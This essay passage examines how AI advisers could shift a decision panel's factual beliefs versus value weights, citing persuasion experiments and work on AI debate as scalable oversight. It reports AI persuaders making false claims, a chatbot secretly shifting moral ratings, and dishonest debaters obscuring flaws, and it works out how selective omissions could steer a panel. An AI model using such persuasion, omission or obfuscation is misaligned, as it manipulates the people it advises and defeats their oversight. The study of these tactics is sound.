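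Urging the members to be objective may achieve less. According to *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, people often think moral considerations can justify believing something that the evidence doesn't support, such as that a friend is innocent of a crime. A member who reasons this way may see nothing wrong with it. The ministry also shouldn't treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, since Cao (2026) found that moral conviction made people more confident in their factual judgments but not more accurate. Testing members on questions with known answers, as analysts test experts, would be a better guide.

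### Words that describe and judge at once

Even an unbiased panel may report values as facts, because some words both describe and judge. Calling a teacher cruel describes how he treats children and also condemns it. Philosophers call such terms thick concepts, and Hilary Putnam used them to argue that facts and values are not two separate classes of statement.

"Genuine relationship" is a term of this kind. Suppose two panels assess chatbots that people use as companions. One reports that 60% of regular users have a genuine relationship with their chatbot, and the other reports that none do. The panels may agree on how long users talk to their chatbots and how lonely those users feel. But the first panel counts any bond in which the user feels understood, while the second requires a partner who could be hurt or could leave. Their figures differ because they disagree about what makes a relationship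 worth having, even though the disagreement looks factual.

The usual remedy is to replace the thick term with plainer measures, such as a loneliness score and the hours that users spend with friends. The panels then express their views about relationships through the weights they give these measures. Putnam doubted that anyone could always extract the descriptive part of a thick term. He thought that people who did not grasp what is bad about cruelty would not know which new cases to call cruel. Likewise, someone who saw nothing special in human company might draw up a list of measures that misses what the second panel cared about.

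The choice of measure can also settle a question of value without anyone noticing. If the ministry defines "harm to the ecosystem" as a loss of crop pollination, it has decided that the extinction of a beetle that pollinates nothing is harmless. Agreeing on a definition of "harm" can therefore decide part of the dispute, rather than just clear up a misunderstanding as a definition of "lost species" would.

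A facilitator can check for this by showing each panel the proposed measures and asking whether two options with identical scores could still differ in a way that matters to the panel. If so, the table needs another criterion. This may be enough in practice, though it doesn't refute Putnam. Mazur, who tried out the referee's role in the power-line dispute, thought that facts and values only needed to be roughly separated. The panels don't have to agree on what a genuine relationship is, as long as the measures cover whatever is at stake in the decision.

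### How much evidence is enough?

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgments even when they use purely descriptive language. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk.

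In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas compares a hospital with a court. An emergency room treats many people who turn out to be healthy to avoid missing a heart attack, while a court acquits some guilty people to avoid convicting the innocent.

A short calculation gives the threshold. Let q be the probability that a claim is true, f the cost of a false alarm and m the cost of a miss. Accepting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − q)f, and rejecting it has an expected cost of qm. Accepting is therefore better when

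q > f / (f + m)

A probability just above 1% is enough to justify raising the alarm if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, but the probability has to exceed about 91% if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss.

Douglas's main example is a 1978 study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Researchers gave rats one of three doses or none for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Maine weakened its water-quality standards with the help of an industry-sponsored re-evaluation.

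#### Two cancer rates from one set of slides

Something similar could divide the ministry's panels. Suppose the insecticide for spraying mosquito pools might cause liver cancer, and a laboratory has slides from 50 rats that received it and 50 that did not. Each panel has its own pathologist, and the two pathologists agree on the probability that each slide shows cancer:

| Probability of cancer | Exposed rats | Unexposed rats |
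|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 28 | 42 |

The assisted panel's pathologist considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a false alarm, so she records a cancer whenever the probability is above 0.2. The unassisted panel's pathologist considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, so his threshold is 0.8. They disagree about how to record the slides in the middle row:

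| | Cancer rate, exposed | Cancer rate, unexposed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted panel (threshold 0.2) | 44% | 16% | 28 points |
| Unassisted panel (threshold 0.8) | 20% | 4% | 16 points |

If the ministry rejects any insecticide that raises the rate by more than 20 points in this test, it would reject this one on one panel's figures and allow it on the other's. A swap test would classify the 12-point gap as a difference in belief, even though the pathologists hold the same belief about every slide. The assisted panel might also count its concern for health twice, once when its pathologist records the slides and again when it gives health a high weight.

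#### Could scientists just report the probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable each one is and let decision-makers apply their own values. In the example, each pathologist would add up the probabilities instead of counting cancers. Both would then expect 15.2 cancers among the exposed rats and 6.3 among the others, which gives rates of 30.4% and 12.6%, a difference of 17.8 percentage points.

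Rudner anticipated this move, and Douglas repeats his answer. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 has to decide that this estimate is reliable enough to report, which requires another judgment about how serious an error would be. Estimating how reliable the estimate is requires the same kind of judgment again. In practice, Douglas adds, researchers often take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to account for it in the analysis.

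The regress seems less damaging than the original problem. A pathologist can be 40% confident that a slide shows cancer without accepting the hypothesis that 40% is the correct figure. And even if values affect the estimate, they may not affect it enough to matter. Suppose cautious and relaxed pathologists would give the doubtful slides probabilities of cancer ranging from 0.3 to 0.5. The difference between exposed and unexposed rats would then range from 16.6 to 19.0 points, so the insecticide would always pass the ministry's 20-point test. With thresholds, the difference ranged from 16 to 28 points. The probabilities still depend on values, but not enough to change the result under a 20-point rule, although they could change it under an 18-point rule.

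Douglas's objection is stronger when scientists must choose between whole models. Toxicologists disagree about whether some carcinogens have a safe dose. Suppose people will receive a hundredth of the rats' dose and respond to it as rats do. If the risk rises in a straight line from zero, a 17.8-point increase in rats implies about 1,780 extra cancers per million people. If there is a safe dose and it is higher than the dose people receive, there will be no extra cancers. A toxicologist who picks one model without saying so may have decided whether the ministry will spray. She should report both results, with the reasons for and against each model and a probability for each if she can defend one. The ministry can then see whether its decision depends on the choice of model.

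Scientists make too many such choices in their work to refer each one to a ministry. Douglas therefore proposes in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* that an expert may use her values to decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, given the consequences of error, but not as evidence about the facts. For example, someone about to shout "Fire!" in a crowded building should consider the harm a false alarm could do when deciding how sure she needs to be, but not when judging whether there is a fire.

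This rule also helps distinguish inductive risk from motivated reasoning. The two pathologists disagreed only about the doubtful slides, and clearer slides would have removed their disagreement. If one had refused to record a cancer on slides that both considered 90% likely to show it, a threshold of 0.8 could not have explained the refusal.

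## What AI assistance changes in the people it advises

AI advisers could change a panel's recommendation by changing what its members expect to happen, how much they care about each outcome, or which options and criteria they consider. Several large experiments show that talking to a language model changes people's conclusions, but most recorded only the conclusions, so they give indirect evidence about which of those three things changed.

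### Persuading people with facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated it again. In the average condition, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards that side, compared with a control group. In a follow-up of people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

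The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Moral reframing, which ties a position to values the listener already holds, did worse than the simple instruction. This suggests the models persuaded people more through beliefs than through values.

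A model with automated web search rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But the most persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate claims. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. The false claims may have been a by-product of making more claims, because telling another model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

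Lin and colleagues (2025) found smaller effects in the 2024 US presidential election, where people's opinions were probably more settled. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. The effect reached double digits for a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

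Supplying facts was again among the best predictors of successful persuasion. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the models lost more than half of their persuasive effect when they could not use facts and evidence. Most of their claims were accurate, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made inaccurate claims more often. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, whereas members of an AI-assisted panel would probably expect neutral advice.

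#### Competing with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and had three weeks' notice to prepare. The outcome was again agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale:

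| Persuader | Points moved, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

When limited to human writing speed and length, the AI was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all conditions, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion (R² = 0.89), but it can't explain everything. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, to only about five, yet they were as persuasive as the AI was with 12.

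The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed largely unable to recognise inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A panel that votes the same day it talks to its advisers would therefore vote when their influence is probably near its strongest.

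#### Does a fact always change a belief?

These experiments suggest that AI persuades people mainly by giving them information, but that doesn't prove it changes beliefs rather than weights. Suppose an adviser truthfully tells a panel member that many of the people who die of malaria are young children. Her estimate of the number of deaths need not change, but she may raise her weight on deaths averted from 0.4 to 0.5. If she puts the probability of spread at 0.3, her score for release rises from 73.6 to 78 and her score for waiting falls from 80 to 75. She would then recommend release instead of waiting because the information changed her priorities.

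Some experiments measure beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who held an economic misconception talked to ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for economists' consensus view without fabricating evidence. They answered the same factual question before and after the conversation. ChatGPT was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

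Other researchers have used AI conversations to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found no evidence that describing the AI as an expert made it less effective, and attributes its success to the facts it provides. But *Just the Facts* (2026) points out that participants in the original version of these experiments often rated a statement that included their own evidence, so a lower rating might mean only that they had given up one piece of evidence. Similarly, a panel member might abandon one reason for expecting the gene drive to spread but still expect it to. The ministry should therefore ask her how likely she thinks the spread is, as well as what she thinks of each argument.

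### Do chatbots change people's values?

In the footbridge trolley problem, the facts are supposed to be fixed: pushing the man saves five people. If advice changes people's answers, it may seem to have changed their values. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this on 1,269 people in a replication of their earlier work. Participants read advice for or against pushing the man, either with an argument or without one, from what they believed was ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The table shows how many then thought it was right to push him:

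| Source of advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice changed the share by 43 to 59 percentage points, but the argument made no significant difference. It is hard to see how a bare recommendation could change how much someone values five lives. Krügel and colleagues think people welcomed any advice that helped them out of a painful choice. If so, the participants deferred to the adviser without necessarily changing their beliefs or values.

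The experiment measured only verdicts. Because everyone received advice, it can't show how far people moved from what they would have said alone. The analysis also excluded people who couldn't correctly identify the advice or its source, which may make the effect look larger. The advice came from ChatGPT in December 2022, and later versions declined to take a side in this dilemma.

Deference to advisers would undermine a swap test. If a panel's recorded beliefs and value weights imply release, but it recommends waiting because its advisers suggested it, the test would explain a recommendation the panel didn't make.

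#### Ratings of immoral acts

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot.

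When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. The neutral conversations had no such effect. Participants liked both chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing.

The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the result for stricter judgments. The chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, but extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people repeat them. The neutral conversations would show little of this drift on average, because they started from an average rating of 5.4, where drift up and down would mostly cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

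Despite the paper's title, these ratings are also verdicts. Participants could become more lenient towards the manager because they now believe the relative will improve, or because they now value family loyalty more. The effect on how much punishment participants wanted was weaker and less consistent.

#### An experiment that measured priorities

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) comes closer to measuring value weights. In its preregistered experiment, 200 adults read dilemmas, wrote advice and answered a questionnaire about their own values in each of three phases. In the second phase, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice, while the others read a fixed AI-generated response. The paper reports that the conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns.

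This is better evidence about values than a changed verdict on a trolley problem. But a questionnaire about general priorities does not measure how many insect species a person would give up to save 20,000 lives. The experiment also compared two kinds of AI assistance, so it shows the effect of conversation, not the effect of AI help compared with none.

### Writing with a biased assistant

AI can influence people without openly advising them. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an AI writing assistant that offered biased suggestions. The issues included the death penalty and voting by people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes then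 moved towards the position the suggestions favoured. A summary from the news aggregator Particle.news puts the change at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that warnings about bias did little to reduce it.

The outcome was again people's attitude toward a policy, which could reflect either their beliefs or their values. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports more success with warnings, but it tested conversations rather than writing suggestions.

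The suggestions may also affect which points people think of. Bhat (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the AI's suggestions became a central part of the work and replaced some of the writers' own thinking. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text. A panel member who drafts her list of concerns this way might never think of relations with neighbouring countries, even if she would have cared about them.

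AI can also distort the record of what a panel thinks. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write paragraphs about political opinions with and without AI, and had 11,091 readers judge them. The writers seemed more opinionated when they used AI. If the assisted panel used AI to write its report and the unassisted panel didn't, the ministry might mistake a difference in style for a difference in priorities. It should instead compare the numbers each member gave.

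### When AI mediates a group discussion

The best-known AI system for group deliberation is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and published their results in 2024. It is designed to find common ground instead of arguing for a position. Members of a small group write their opinions, and the system drafts statements that it predicts they will endorse. The members then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

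*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a sample of 5,734 UK residents. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% of participants preferred the AI system's statements, and the system did better than human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that the groups were less divided afterwards.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the part of the project that most resembled a citizens' assembly. Groups of four or five people spent about 15 minutes on each question in three weekly sessions, without the fact-finding or expert testimony of a real assembly. New evidence from experts therefore can't explain why their positions converged. Participants could still have learned facts from one another's opinions, reconsidered their priorities or simply moved towards the majority, and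 measuring their positions doesn't show which of these happened.

Support rose more for majority positions than for minority ones, even though the revised statements gave minority views more than their proportional share of attention. This is some evidence that people moved towards the majority view.

Searching for widely acceptable statements may also encourage spurious agreement. Both of the ministry's panels might endorse "release the mosquitoes once it is safe", even though one thinks it is already safe and the other expects it never will be. Critics discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* argue more broadly that optimising for consensus can conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that choosing what to optimise is itself a value judgement.

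*Habermolt* (2026) describes a newer approach in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because mediated discussions still require people to read and write throughout. But if the representatives change their positions, the people they represent may still hold their original beliefs and value weights. The ministry would have to ask those people whether they accept each change.

### Misleading people with true statements

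David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies of political persuasion, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Suppose the drive spread to other insects in three of ten cage trials. A panel that hears about all ten might put the probability of spread at 0.3. With equal weights, it would then recommend release by 78 to 75.

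An adviser who prefers waiting could describe the three trials in which the drive spread and only two of the others. If the panel thought these were the only trials, it might estimate the probability of spread at 0.6. The score for release would then fall to 66, and the panel would recommend waiting, even though the adviser had described all five trials accurately.

The adviser could also leave the probability at 0.3 and choose which criteria to mention. Suppose the panel would give any new criterion a weight of 0.2 and reduce its other weights in proportion. On relations with neighbouring countries, release scores 20 and waiting scores 100. On avoiding school days lost to malaria, release scores 100 and waiting scores 40.

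| Criteria the adviser adds | Score for release | Score for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 75 |
| Relations with neighbours | 66.4 | 80 |
| School days | 82.4 | 68 |
| Both | 70.8 | 73 |

The panel recommends release by a wide margin if the adviser mentions only school days, but recommends waiting if the adviser mentions both criteria. The panel may sincerely care about whatever it hears about, so no one could tell from its weights that the adviser had been selective. An adviser could similarly omit an option, such as the drive that fades out.

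Checking the adviser's claims would not reveal these omissions. *Verification Required* (2026) studies a similar problem in a game where one player, the sender, knows the attributes of something and chooses which to report to another player. Under one set of rules, a perfect verification tool can cancel the sender's reward if it catches a lie, but the sender can leave out an inconvenient attribute without penalty.

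Persuaders seem to rarely mislead with true statements alone, at least when they are trying to win an argument about a question with a correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), statements that were technically true but encouraged the wrong answer appeared in 37% of AI persuaders' conversations and 25% of human persuaders' conversations. Outright falsehoods appeared in 51% of the AI persuaders' conversations and 49% of the humans'. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements without any false ones.

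But judges often disagreed about which statements were misleading, so these counts are uncertain. Policy questions also offer more opportunities to use true facts selectively, because there are usually many on each side. The evidence on whether misleading statements work is mixed. In one analysis they were associated with 58% higher odds of success, while in another only flattery predicted success.

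An adviser can leave something out without being deceptive, since no adviser can mention everything. The ministry could look for a pattern of omissions by having independent experts list the main facts, options and criteria in advance, then checking which ones the advisers raised with each panel.

### Measuring beliefs and weights before and after

None of these experiments measured both factual beliefs and value weights before and after AI assistance and also included a comparison group without AI. A study that did could show how much of a change in a group's recommendation came from changed beliefs and how much from changed weights.

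Researchers would recruit people who agreed to take part whether or not their panel had AI advisers, then randomly assign them to panels and randomly choose which panels received advisers. They would ask for consent first because sceptics could otherwise avoid the assisted panels, and the two groups would differ before anyone received advice. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes a study in which people, especially AI sceptics, were less willing to join AI-facilitated deliberation.

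Before the discussion, each member would privately list the options and criteria that came to mind, then give their probabilities, their weights over fixed ranges, and finally a recommendation. The assisted panels would get access to their advisers only after these steps. *Borrowed or kept?* used a similar safeguard in an experiment on AI and reasoning, where some participants could not open the AI panel until they had submitted a position and an outline.

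Both groups would answer the same questions after deliberating, with the same interviewer. The average results might look like this:

| | Unassisted panels | Assisted panels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of spread, before | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of spread, after | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Weight on deaths averted, before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight on deaths averted, after | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Margin for release over waiting, after | 5.0 | −9.2 |

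The assisted panels raised their probability of spread by 0.10, while the unassisted panels lowered theirs by 0.05, so the advisers' effect on beliefs was 0.15. Their effect on the weight for deaths was −0.08. The averaging formula attributes 6.5 points of the 14.2-point gap to beliefs and 7.7 to weights. Someone who saw only the final recommendations might have assumed that the advisers had simply informed the panels about the risk.

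The first round of questions could affect the discussion by making members more aware of their priorities. To check, the researchers could give some panels in each group only the final questions. They could also have some advisers discuss only facts and others only priorities. If the advisers who discussed only facts still changed members' priorities, that would be direct evidence that factual information can alter them.

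Comparing one assisted panel with one unassisted panel would not be enough, because any two panels differ. Suppose the changes in the probability that each person assigns to spread have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 98 people in each group if everyone answered independently. But panel members influence one another, so their answers are likely to be correlated. If the correlation within panels of 12 is 0.1, the researchers need 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1 times as many people, or about 18 panels in each group.

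They should also ask the same questions again several months later. If the change in beliefs lasted but the change in weights faded, the assisted panels might no longer support their original recommendation. For example, if the probability of spread stayed at 0.40 and the weight on deaths returned to 0.5, their margin in favour of waiting would shrink from 9.2 points to one.

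## Whether facts can be checked and weights cannot

It is too simple to say that facts can be checked while weights can only be argued about. Suppose AI advisers raise a panel's probability that the gene drive will spread, and also lower its weight on malaria deaths. Nobody can check some of the most important facts before the ministry has to decide, so it may not learn in time whether the new probability is a mistake. The new weight may depend on a belief that an entomologist could quickly correct.

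### Degrees of checkability

Even if someone could check a claim in principle, the evidence may arrive after the decision, or only the adviser who made the claim may be able to assess it. The table lists some claims that the panels might rely on, roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Claim | Checkable in principle? | Before the decision? | Without relying on the adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 people in the region died of malaria last year | Yes | Yes | Yes, from hospital and burial records |
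| Hybrids with a related species are sterile | Yes | Yes, within months | Yes, an insect laboratory can breed them |
| The AI adviser's simulation of the region's insects has no serious errors | Yes | Yes | Only if someone else can follow the code |
| The drive will reach another species within ten years of release | Yes | No | Yes, by trapping insects |
| 10,000 more people would have died if the ministry had waited | Only indirectly | No | Perhaps, by studying similar regions |
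| The region will have fewer insect species in 500 years because of the release | Barely | No | Not by anyone alive now |

Experiments can test causal claims, but usually under artificial conditions. A cage trial can show that a gene drive doesn't pass to a related species. To conclude that it won't pass in a wetland either, someone has to judge how closely the cage resembles the wetland.

Forecasts are harder to check, partly because a single outcome rarely refutes a probability. Suppose one panel puts the probability of spread at 0.1 and the other at 0.4. If the drive spreads, that outcome was four times as likely under the second panel's figure. If it doesn't, that outcome was only 1.5 times as likely under the first panel's figure (0.9 against 0.6). A ministry that had considered the two figures equally credible would then be only 60% confident in the first. Ten independent releases without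 any spread would favour the first figure by about 58 to 1, but the ministry is unlikely to see ten comparable releases.

Claims about what would have happened otherwise are even harder to check. The consequence table has a row for each option, but the ministry will observe the outcome of only the option it chooses. If it releases the mosquitoes and deaths fall by 18,000, it still has to estimate how far they would have fallen without the release.

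A disagreement about the distant future can be entirely factual and still go unresolved during the participants' lifetimes, because there may be little to observe in the meantime. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even the strongest crux would have closed only about 5% of the gap between one pair of forecasters by 2030.

### Checking a more capable adviser

The adviser's simulation raises a different difficulty, because the answer is available now but the panel may be unable to recognise it. This is an example of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

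In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI system judges between them. They hoped a debater would find it easier to expose a false step than to defend one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right only half the time.

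Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate and a single adviser on claims about COVID-19. Their 68 judges included equal numbers of people who accepted the scientific consensus and people who doubted it. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after).

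The single adviser was more persuasive when it was right. It changed the judge's answer 74.7% of the time when only the judge was wrong, but it also talked the judge out of a correct answer about half the time when only the adviser was wrong. More capable advisers may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger single advisers and became less accurate as a result.

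Judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy, though it was still not very useful. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25.

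*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger AI model and less familiar scientific topics, with 507 human participants across five experiments. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again produced no improvement. However, the judges in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so their accuracy would have risen by almost nine points even if the debate had only confused them into guessing.

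The results for groups are more relevant to a panel. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes after the debate and weighted them by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with others did not help individual judges, whose accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. A ministry that uses debate should probably record each panel member's judgement as soon as the debate ends and count those judgements instead of asking for a consensus.

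#### When does a critic help?

The ministry could save the panel's time by having a weaker AI system judge the debates, but the evidence for this is mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could have been due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On programming and logic problems with known answers, a strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of models they tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than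 the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the ministry could easily test a critic in advance on problems with known answers, much as analysts test experts with seed questions.

Most of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit. Debate may not be the best format for every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the advisers work through their differences step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while the two stronger ones did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

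#### Arguments that a judge can sample

A dishonest debater may be able to make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way around it that depends on how much error an argument can tolerate.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. An adviser reports that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half really do, so the adviser must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. A critic who randomly picks one of the papers reported as supporting the claim therefore has at least a (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a misreported one. After ten random picks, the chance of finding at least one is about 94%.

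Suppose the adviser claims the support of 50 papers out of 99. A single misreported paper would reverse the conclusion, and a critic who checked ten of the 50 would have only a 20% chance of finding it. Li and colleagues' rules let the critic object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the adviser loses.

Random checking saves more work when each piece of evidence needs evidence of its own. If each claim has 99 supporting claims, and this continues for three levels, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If each level allows as much error as the two-thirds example, one random path to the bottom has at least a 1/64 chance of reaching a falsehood. Checking about 300 paths would find a falsehood with 99% probability, and a person would judge one small claim at the end of each path.

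This rule rejects some true claims. If exactly 50 of 99 papers supported the claim, an honest adviser would have to find a more robust argument or lose the debate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which introduced the stability requirement behind this approach, treats such rejections as erring on the side of safety.

Other theoretical work reduces how much the judge has to do. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a form of debate in which one system reports each step of a long computation and a cross-examiner disputes one step, so the judge rules only on that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that, in theory, a judge needs to inspect only a small part of a debate to reach the right verdict.

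These guarantees all assume that people answer the smallest questions correctly. That is reasonable for a line of arithmetic but shaky for "this cage resembles the wetland closely enough". *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a paper on using debate to train models, warns that results may differ on tasks with value judgements or ambiguous answers. Debate also can't supply missing evidence. The panel may learn from it whether the simulation's code is sound, but if nobody has released a gene drive in a wetland, two advisers can argue about the result indefinitely.

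### Mistakes in weights

People can test a set of weights in at least three ways. One is to look for contradictions. Suppose a panel member considers one insect species worth 2,000 lives, and would spend at most $40 million to save a species. She should then be willing to spend at most $20,000 to avert a death. If she also thinks the ministry should pay up to $200,000 per death averted, her two limits differ by a factor of ten.

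Another is to ask for her weights again later, as in the earlier check for inconsistency.

She can also apply her weights to other cases. Equal weights on deaths and species, over the ranges the panels used, imply that one species is worth 2,000 lives. Suppose a clinic that will save 2,000 people stands on the only habitat of a rare beetle. With those weights, she should be indifferent between keeping the clinic and demolishing it to save the beetle. If that appals her, she can change her weights or explain why the cases differ, perhaps because nobody can recall a gene drive once it is released.

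Someone who cared nothing about malaria victims could pass all three tests. A set of probabilities can likewise be consistent and stable and still be badly wrong. But people can eventually compare many probabilities with what happens, and there is no obvious equivalent for a weight.

### Values that depend on facts

The economist Lionel Robbins thought that analysis could help people who disagreed about means, but that a disagreement about ends was "a case of thy blood or mine". His example of a disagreement about ends was whether it is moral to charge interest on a loan. Like Friedman, he assumed that evidence could add little once a dispute was about values.

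In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, Sen (1967) asked how Robbins could know that a disagreement about interest was of that kind. Sen called a value judgement basic for a person if no change in her factual beliefs would make her revise it, and non-basic otherwise. For example, someone may judge that a country is better off whenever its national income rises. Her judgement is non-basic if she would take it back on learning that the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer.

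One non-basic judgement may depend on another. Sen imagined someone who thinks the government should not let the money supply grow faster than national output. That judgement depends on a theory about what causes inflation. If the theory turns out to be wrong, the person may retreat to the judgement that the government should do nothing that leads to inflation. That judgement may in turn depend on factual beliefs about what inflation does.

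A single counterexample shows that a judgement is non-basic, but nobody can show that one is basic. The person who holds it can't be sure, because neither she nor an analyst who puts hypothetical cases to her can think of every possible change in the facts. Putnam (2004) concludes in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* that it is risky to assume facts are irrelevant to an important disagreement about values.

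Sen's argument doesn't show that every judgement is non-basic, though. A judgement that survives every case anyone can think of may well be basic, even if nobody can prove it. Two people could also agree on every relevant fact and still weight values differently. According to Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, Sen rejected the view that value judgements are closed to rational discussion, but accepted that they differ markedly from factual ones.

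#### A weight that turns out to be a belief

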